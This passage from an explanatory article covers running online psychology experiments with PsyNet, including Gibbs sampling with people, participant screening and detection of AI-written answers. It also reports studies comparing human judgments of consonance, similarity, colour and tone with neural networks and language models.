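Payment depends on the researcher's estimate of how long each page should take. PsyNet's *Timelines* tutorial gives £10 per hour as an example of a reasonable wage. At that rate, a page estimated to take five seconds pays about 1.4 pence. Participants earn the same amount if they take longer, so they have no reason to work slowly. The pay is fair only if the estimates are accurate, since a page that takes twice as long as expected halves the real hourly wage.

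Researchers can also test an experiment with simulated participants (bots). The standard test sends a bot through the whole timeline and reports any errors. It checks the code on the server but not the pages in the browser, so researchers still have to click through the experiment by hand. They can also write their own rules for the bots' answers to simulate a whole study before paying participants.

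### The settings of a GSP experiment

The example experiment that Harrison and colleagues supply with PsyNet asks people to match colours to the words "tree", "rock", "carrot" and "banana". Each colour has three dimensions (red, green and blue), with values from 0 to 255. A handful of settings turns this task into a GSP experiment:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `chain_type` | `"across"` | Different people supply the steps of a chain; `"within"` would give each person their own chains |
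| `chains_per_experiment` | 8 | There is one chain for each of the four words in each of two participant groups |
| `trials_per_node` | 2 | The chain collects two responses before it moves on |
| `max_trials_per_participant` | 4 | Each person completes at most four ordinary trials |
| `n_repeat_trials` | 3 | Each person then repeats three trials |
| `resample_free_parameter` | `True` | The slider starts at a random position |

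The random starting position matters because a careless participant may submit a response without moving the slider. If the slider started at the previous person's value, that response would look like agreement. With a random start, the response adds noise instead.

PsyNet compares the repeated trials with the originals to calculate a consistency score, and the example pays a larger bonus for a higher score. The pass mark is −1, so the score in effect sets the bonus but excludes no one. The example also includes a test in which six bots move the slider at random. The test confirms that three bots end up in each group and that each bot completes seven trials, four ordinary and three repeated.

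### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

A trial maker can also use a statistical model to choose each participant's next task. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, added this ability to PsyNet and tried it in two experiments with 200 participants, using trivia questions about the solar system and American history.

The first experiment measured how much each person knew. After every answer, the software updated its estimates of the person's knowledge and the difficulty of the questions. It then calculated which remaining question should reduce the uncertainty most, and asked that one. If a person will almost certainly get a question right, the answer changes the estimate very little. The test ended when no remaining question was expected to provide enough information to be worth asking. This approach needed 30–40% fewer trials than a test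 that did not adapt.

The second experiment was designed to find the question that best separated people with and without a college education. The adaptive design identified the best question up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. To build both experiments, Gautheron and colleagues replaced only the part of PsyNet's trial maker that selects the next node. Their adaptive design is meant to choose the most useful next trial, whereas GSP needs many samples to map a whole distribution.

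### Screening participants and detecting AI-generated answers

Experimenters cannot see what equipment online participants use or whether they understand the task. The singing study therefore began with sound calibration, a recording test, a headphone check and a short singing test that also measured each person's vocal range. A common headphone check asks listeners which of three tones is the quietest. One tone is played in opposite phase in the left and right channels, so it partly cancels out over loudspeakers, and people without headphones are likely to choose the wrong tone. According to Cambridge's Centre for Music and Science, PsyNet includes audio screening tests and tools for analysing recordings.

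The right check depends on the stimulus. A colour-blind participant may set a hue slider almost at random, and someone who doesn't know the word "lavender" can only guess, so Harrison and colleagues screened for colour vision and vocabulary in some of their studies. Participants who pass screening may still stop paying attention later. Repeated trials help detect this, and PsyNet can remove a participant whose score falls too low, during the task or at the end.

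Consistency checks are less useful against participants who let an AI model answer for them, because the model may well answer consistently. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, a PsyNet study co-authored by Marjieh. In it, 333 people and the AI model GPT-4 Turbo planned, wrote, reviewed and revised short stories in chains. The researchers told participants not to use AI, ran a browser check for automated visitors, blocked pasting and recorded typing activity. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

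Some AI-written text still got through. The team excluded contributions whose writers admitted using AI and texts that appeared without any typing. They also excluded a story about a dragon and a world without pain, which several participants in different chains had submitted, because they suspected it came from an outside source. In total they dropped 40 of 467 stories, or about 9%. This doesn't tell us how many participants cheated, because the 40 include later stories in the same chains that other people or the study's own AI had built on a suspect text. The checks could also miss anyone who retyped an AI's answer.

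Chains are especially vulnerable to this kind of contamination because one bad response becomes the starting point for everyone after it. The study also shows how undetected AI text could distort a map of human representations by making people's ideas look more alike than they are. On a measure of how much stories differ in meaning, chains written entirely by people scored 0.53 and chains written entirely by AI scored 0.19. Participants in a typical GSP experiment are probably less tempted to use AI, since moving a slider takes far less effort than writing a story, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

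## Testing computational models against the human data

Once an experiment has mapped people's judgments, researchers can check whether a theory or an AI model predicts the same map. Musical consonance is a good first example because two long-standing theories of it make the same predictions for ordinary notes but different ones for artificial notes.

### Two theories of consonance

Consonance is the pleasantness of notes that sound together. A note from a piano or a voice is a mixture of pure tones called partials. In a harmonic note, the partials are whole-number multiples of the lowest frequency, so a note at 200 Hz also has partials at 400, 600 and 800 Hz. The strength and spacing of the partials contribute to timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a guitar.

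Interference theories, which go back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, explain dissonance by beats. Two pure tones with slightly different frequencies, played together, pulsate at a rate equal to the difference. For example, 400 Hz and 420 Hz beat 20 times a second, which sounds rough. According to these theories, a chord is pleasant if few of its partials beat against each other. According to harmonicity theories, a chord is pleasant if its combined partials resemble those of a single harmonic note.

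The interference and harmonicity theories both favour simple frequency ratios, such as 2:1 (the octave) and 3:2 (the fifth), for harmonic notes. Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues (2024) changed the notes' partials to separate the two theories in *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms and suggest perceptual origins*. They ran 23 experiments with 4,272 participants and 235,440 judgments, and compared the results with an existing interference model and a harmonicity model that Harrison had helped to develop.

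In most of the experiments, people heard two notes and rated their pleasantness from 1 to 7. The interval between the notes could take any value, usually from 0 to 15 semitones, so the ratings could also reveal preferences for intervals that a piano can't play. For harmonic notes, the average ratings of 198 people had eight peaks, which were on average only 0.05 semitones from a whole number of semitones.

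### Stretched notes, quiet partials and slow beats

The team then stretched the notes, so that a note at 200 Hz has its second partial at 420 Hz instead of 400 Hz, and its higher partials also move up. A second stretched note an ordinary octave higher, at 400 Hz, beats against the 420 Hz partial. If the second note is at 420 Hz instead, its lower partials coincide with partials of the first note. The interference model therefore predicts that the preferred octave will move from 12 semitones to 12 × log₂(2.1), or about 12.84. The harmonicity model predicts that most preferences will disappear, because stretched notes are not harmonic, and that any that remain will stay at the usual intervals.

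The preferred octave moved from 12.04 semitones for harmonic notes to 12.78 for stretched ones. Compressed notes shifted preferences the other way, and both effects also appeared among 68 listeners in South Korea. These shifts are strong evidence for interference. Familiarity is unlikely to explain them, since few listeners will have heard music made of stretched notes.

The next experiment contradicted the interference model. It varied the roll-off, which is how quickly the partials get quieter from the lowest to the highest. With a steep roll-off, the upper partials are too quiet to clash much, so the interference model predicts that all intervals should sound about equally pleasant. The 322 participants liked steep roll-offs better overall, but their preferences among intervals stayed the same. A statistical model with separate effects for roll-off and interval, and no interaction between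 them, explained 98% of the variation in the smoothed ratings. The harmonicity model had predicted that these preferences would remain. It also explained why people still preferred the fifth and the octave when the notes were pure tones, for which the interference model predicted no peaks.

Neither model predicted how 1,341 people rated very fine differences in tuning. Around the octave, the ratings for harmonic notes peaked at 11.94 and 12.08 semitones, on either side of the exact ratio. If the lower note is at 300 Hz, an interval of 12.08 semitones produces just under three beats a second. The double peak disappeared with pure tones, which have no upper partials to beat against each other. The team concludes that listeners enjoy slow beats, whereas existing interference models treated all beating as unpleasant. The small deviations from exact ratios in piano tuning may therefore make some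 intervals more attractive. On a piano, a fifth from middle C beats about 0.9 times a second, but a major third beats about ten times a second, which is probably too fast to be pleasant.

Marjieh and colleagues combined the two theories in a weighted average, using the same weights for every experiment. They also changed the interference part so that quiet partials count for more and slow beats count as pleasant. Because they made both changes to fit results they had already seen, the model's success on those experiments does not independently confirm it. The combined model still underestimates how much the octave peak flattens for pure tones, and it does not explain every effect of removing partials.

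### Mapping three-note chords

The team also ran a test with three-note chords (triads). Triads have two intervals to vary instead of one, so ratings of randomly chosen chords would have covered the possible combinations too sparsely. The team therefore used GSP, as in the 2020 chord study, but also changed the partials. Each chain typically ran for 40 steps.

The 228 people who heard harmonic notes favoured the major triad and its inversions (the same three notes in a different order). Their map also had a ridge of chords whose outer notes were an octave apart. The ridge lay at 12.04 semitones for harmonic notes, 12.80 for stretched notes and 11.20 for compressed ones, so the shift in the octave does not depend on the rating task. Maps from two halves of the harmonic data correlated at 0.93.

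The study also provides evidence about why musical scales differ. William Sethares had proposed that the slendro scale of Javanese gamelan music suits the sound of its instruments, including the bonang, a set of small gongs with inharmonic partials. When 170 people rated a synthetic bonang note above a harmonic one, their ratings peaked at 2.6, 4.8 and 12.0 semitones. A common approximation of slendro has notes at 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12. The peaks are close to three of these five notes, which supports the proposal, although the experiment cannot show how the scale developed.

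The combined model describes groups of mostly Western listeners. The Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, appear indifferent to harmonicity, so its weight in the model probably depends on culture. The team could not fit the model to individuals because each person rated too few chords for a reliable profile.

### Predicting similarity from words

For photographs and videos, researchers have no theory as precise as the consonance models. They can instead compare the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that a neural network uses to represent each item, and predict that people will judge items with similar embeddings to be similar. *Words Are All You Need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this method predicts people's similarity judgments, and whether descriptions in words predict them better.

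Comparing 1,000 clips directly would take about 2.5 million judgments, with five ratings for each of the 499,500 pairs. Far fewer captions are needed because each one describes a single clip, so ten per clip make only 10,000 in total. A language model turns the captions into embeddings, and the similarity between two clips' embeddings is the prediction for that pair.

The team also developed STEP-Tag, a chain procedure for collecting short tags:

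1. The first participant sees or hears the item and gives at least one tag.
2. The next participant rates the existing tags from one to five stars, flags any that are irrelevant and can add missing ones.
3. Later participants repeat the second step for at least ten rounds in total. The procedure continues until at least two tags have three or more ratings and an average of three stars, or stops after 20 rounds.

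Only the item's tags change in this chain. Participants earned a cent whenever someone else rated their tag without flagging it. In an exploratory check on video clips, predictions from the final tags correlated at 0.74 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.44 for first-round tags and 0.64 for the dataset's own labels.

### Inter-rater reliability as a ceiling

The team needed human similarity ratings for every pair to score the predictions, so it used smaller datasets: three sets of 120 images, 100 recordings of emotional speech and 100 video clips. A model's score is the correlation between its predicted similarities and the human ones across all pairs.

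Human ratings contain noise, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Researchers therefore compare a model's score to inter-rater reliability. They split the ratings into two halves, correlate the halves, and correct for the smaller amount of data in each. If the halves correlate at r, the corrected reliability is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75.

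This ceiling is approximate. Reliability compares one noisy average with another, whereas a model's predictions need not contain human noise. Under the usual assumptions, a model that perfectly predicted people's true average would correlate with the data at the square root of the reliability, which is 0.87 in this example. A model can therefore score above the reliability without being meaningfully better than people.

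None of the methods reached the ceiling. The 611 networks that processed images, sounds or videos did worst on average, and descriptions did better. Combining the best language model's embeddings with those of the five best perceptual networks came closest for all three kinds of stimuli. Words and perceptual networks evidently capture partly different aspects of what people notice. But the comparison slightly favours the combined method, because the team chose its components by their scores on the same human data.

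Larger image models matched people somewhat better (r = 0.39), as did models with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition (r = 0.26). Both links are weak, since size accounts for about 15% of the differences in how well models matched people, and ImageNet accuracy for about 7%. The image model BEiT, for example, classified images very well but predicted people's similarity judgments poorly.

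In these 2022 results, AI-written captions predicted image similarity poorly (an average correlation of 0.29), so the method needed human descriptions. Image captioning has improved a great deal since then, so that finding may no longer hold.

Other teams' studies disagree about whether larger language models match people better. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two objects was more like a third, and found that the number of parameters had little influence on how well the models matched people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models were closer to people's ratings of word meaning, and that size explained about 16% of the variation. The second result comes from only five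 models, which probably differed in much more than size.

### Language models in place of participants

Researchers can also run a sampling experiment on a language model, giving it the questions that people answered, instead of comparing embeddings. An early example is *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Griffiths wrote without Marjieh. They mapped GPT-4's colours for six of the words from the 2020 colour study in four ways. They asked it for a matching colour outright, asked whether random colours matched, had it choose between two colours as in MCMCP, and had it fill in one missing value as in GSP. GPT-4 received colours only as numbers for hue, saturation and lightness.

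The GSP version usually settled within about ten steps, far sooner than the two-way choices. The researchers then compared GPT-4's distributions with human ones from aggregated GSP. Their distance measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

| Word | Asking outright | Yes or no | Two-way choice | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
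| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The two chain methods came closest to the human distributions for five of the six words, but every distance is large. This is partly because the researchers divided the colour space into 1,800 bins and compared chains of only 500 samples, so even two chains from the same distribution would look quite different. The human distributions were also artificially narrow because the 2020 team had averaged several responses at each step. The study shows that the procedure works on a language model, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 represented these colours as people do.

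In *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024), including Marjieh, had one participant name the tone of a sentence, such as "grateful", and the next write a new sentence in that tone. Alternating between these tasks in a chain is a form of Gibbs sampling over pairs of sentences and tones. The team ran 100-step chains with 955 people and separately with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and collected 4,500 labelled sentences from the people and the same number from the model.

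GPT-4's tones were far less varied than people's. Their entropy, a measure of variety, was 3.10 bits, compared with 5.48 for people. This is equivalent to about nine equally common tones for GPT-4 and about 45 for people. GPT-4 labelled almost a quarter of its sentences "excited", while the most common human label, "grateful", made up only 4%. Across tones, the human and GPT-4 frequencies had a correlation of 0.39.

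Humans and GPT-4 matched much better when both rated how well each of 40 tones fitted each of 80 sentences. The team treated two tones as similar if they received similar ratings across the sentences. The human and GPT-4 similarity matrices correlated at 0.81, largely because both separated positive tones from negative ones. For individual tones, the correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings ranged from 0.89 for "joyful" to 0.30 for "proud". A model can thus organise tones much as people do and still use them with very different frequencies. The study covered only British participants and one model with one set of prompts.

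The most recent of these experiments was run by another team, Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh. Their August 2026 paper, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, reported more than 2.5 million trials with four models that accept images: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. They used 23 targets, including "trustworthy" for faces and "cheap" for art, and ran ten chains of 2,000 trials for each target and model.

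Models given a slider tended to oscillate or move in tiny steps. The researchers therefore changed one slider at random and had the model choose between the old and new images, which combines GSP's one-dimension-at-a-time updates with MCMCP's two-way choice. To check the method, they ran it with Qwen3-VL on the eight colour words from 2020, and the results fell in the expected colour region for every word.

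All four models tended to associate glasses with "intelligent" and smiles with "fun". Faces from the 2020 human chains showed the same associations, but the two studies used different image generators, and the new one reports no matching experiment with people. For "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", all four models' choices also moved away from the "East Asian" end of a slider. This could matter if companies use such models to screen people, but software assigned the slider's label, and the effect may partly come from the image generator.

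Some of the maps are also unreliable. A common check compares chains with different starting points. It gives a value near 1 if they agree, and the usual limit is 1.1. For art, the typical value was about 1.6 for both Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Flash, so many of those chains had not settled. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had much lower values.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026), also by another team, uses language models for Gibbs sampling, redrawing one variable at a time. The aim is to get more consistent samples than a model produces in a single pass, not to study people.

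### What a match shows

A language model may match human data because it was trained on them. The 2020 colour results, for example, were public before GPT-4 came out. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had GPT models rate the similarity of stimuli described in text. The models' best correlations with human data ranged from 0.42 for instrument timbre to 0.92 for pitch. To reduce the problem of prior exposure, the team used new human data for pitch and spoken consonants that could not have been in the models' training data. GPT-4's correlations with these data were 0.92 and 0.57, slightly above the data's reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.46.

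If the human data are new, a model cannot have memorised the ratings, but its training text may still have included a textbook explanation of why notes an octave apart sound alike. A match between model and human ratings is also weak evidence about how people make the judgment, because GPT-4 can work out from text that two colours are similar, while a person looks at them. The match does show that language contains enough information to reproduce much of the human pattern.

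Researchers can look beyond the output by finding a task on which different strategies produce different results. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) used GSP to collect 4×4 tile patterns that people expected, and trained a neural network to uncover such patterns tile by tile. People did better on the human patterns than on machine-made ones with similar statistics, but the network did better on the machine-made ones until the team also trained it on people's descriptions or on programs with reusable parts.

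*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports separately whether models' ratings are similar to people's and whether models relate sentences to one another in a similar way to people. GPT-4 came closest to people on both measures, but models still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

Most of the language models in these comparisons had also gone through post-training, which turns a model trained to predict text (a base model) into a useful assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of post-training using records of 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses from hundreds of psychology experiments. They measured the probability each model assigned to the response each participant gave.

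Post-trained models predicted human responses less accurately than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. However, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models may give more uniform answers than people do, but Binz and colleagues found that this cannot fully explain the gap, because the models also became worse at predicting the most likely human response. Post-training with a different aim can help. Centaur, a model trained on human responses from psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model, even on new tasks.

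By contrast, Studdiford and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions matched human similarity judgments better than models without that training. The two findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Studdiford's team compared maps of how objects relate to one another, and a base model may do badly on that task only because it is worse at answering questions in the required format. Binz's team scored the probabilities of individual responses, which also reflect how much people vary. With conversational tones, too, GPT-4 came close to people on similarity but not on variety. Post-training may have narrowed its range of tones, but Huang and colleagues' data can't show whether it did because they did not test a base model.
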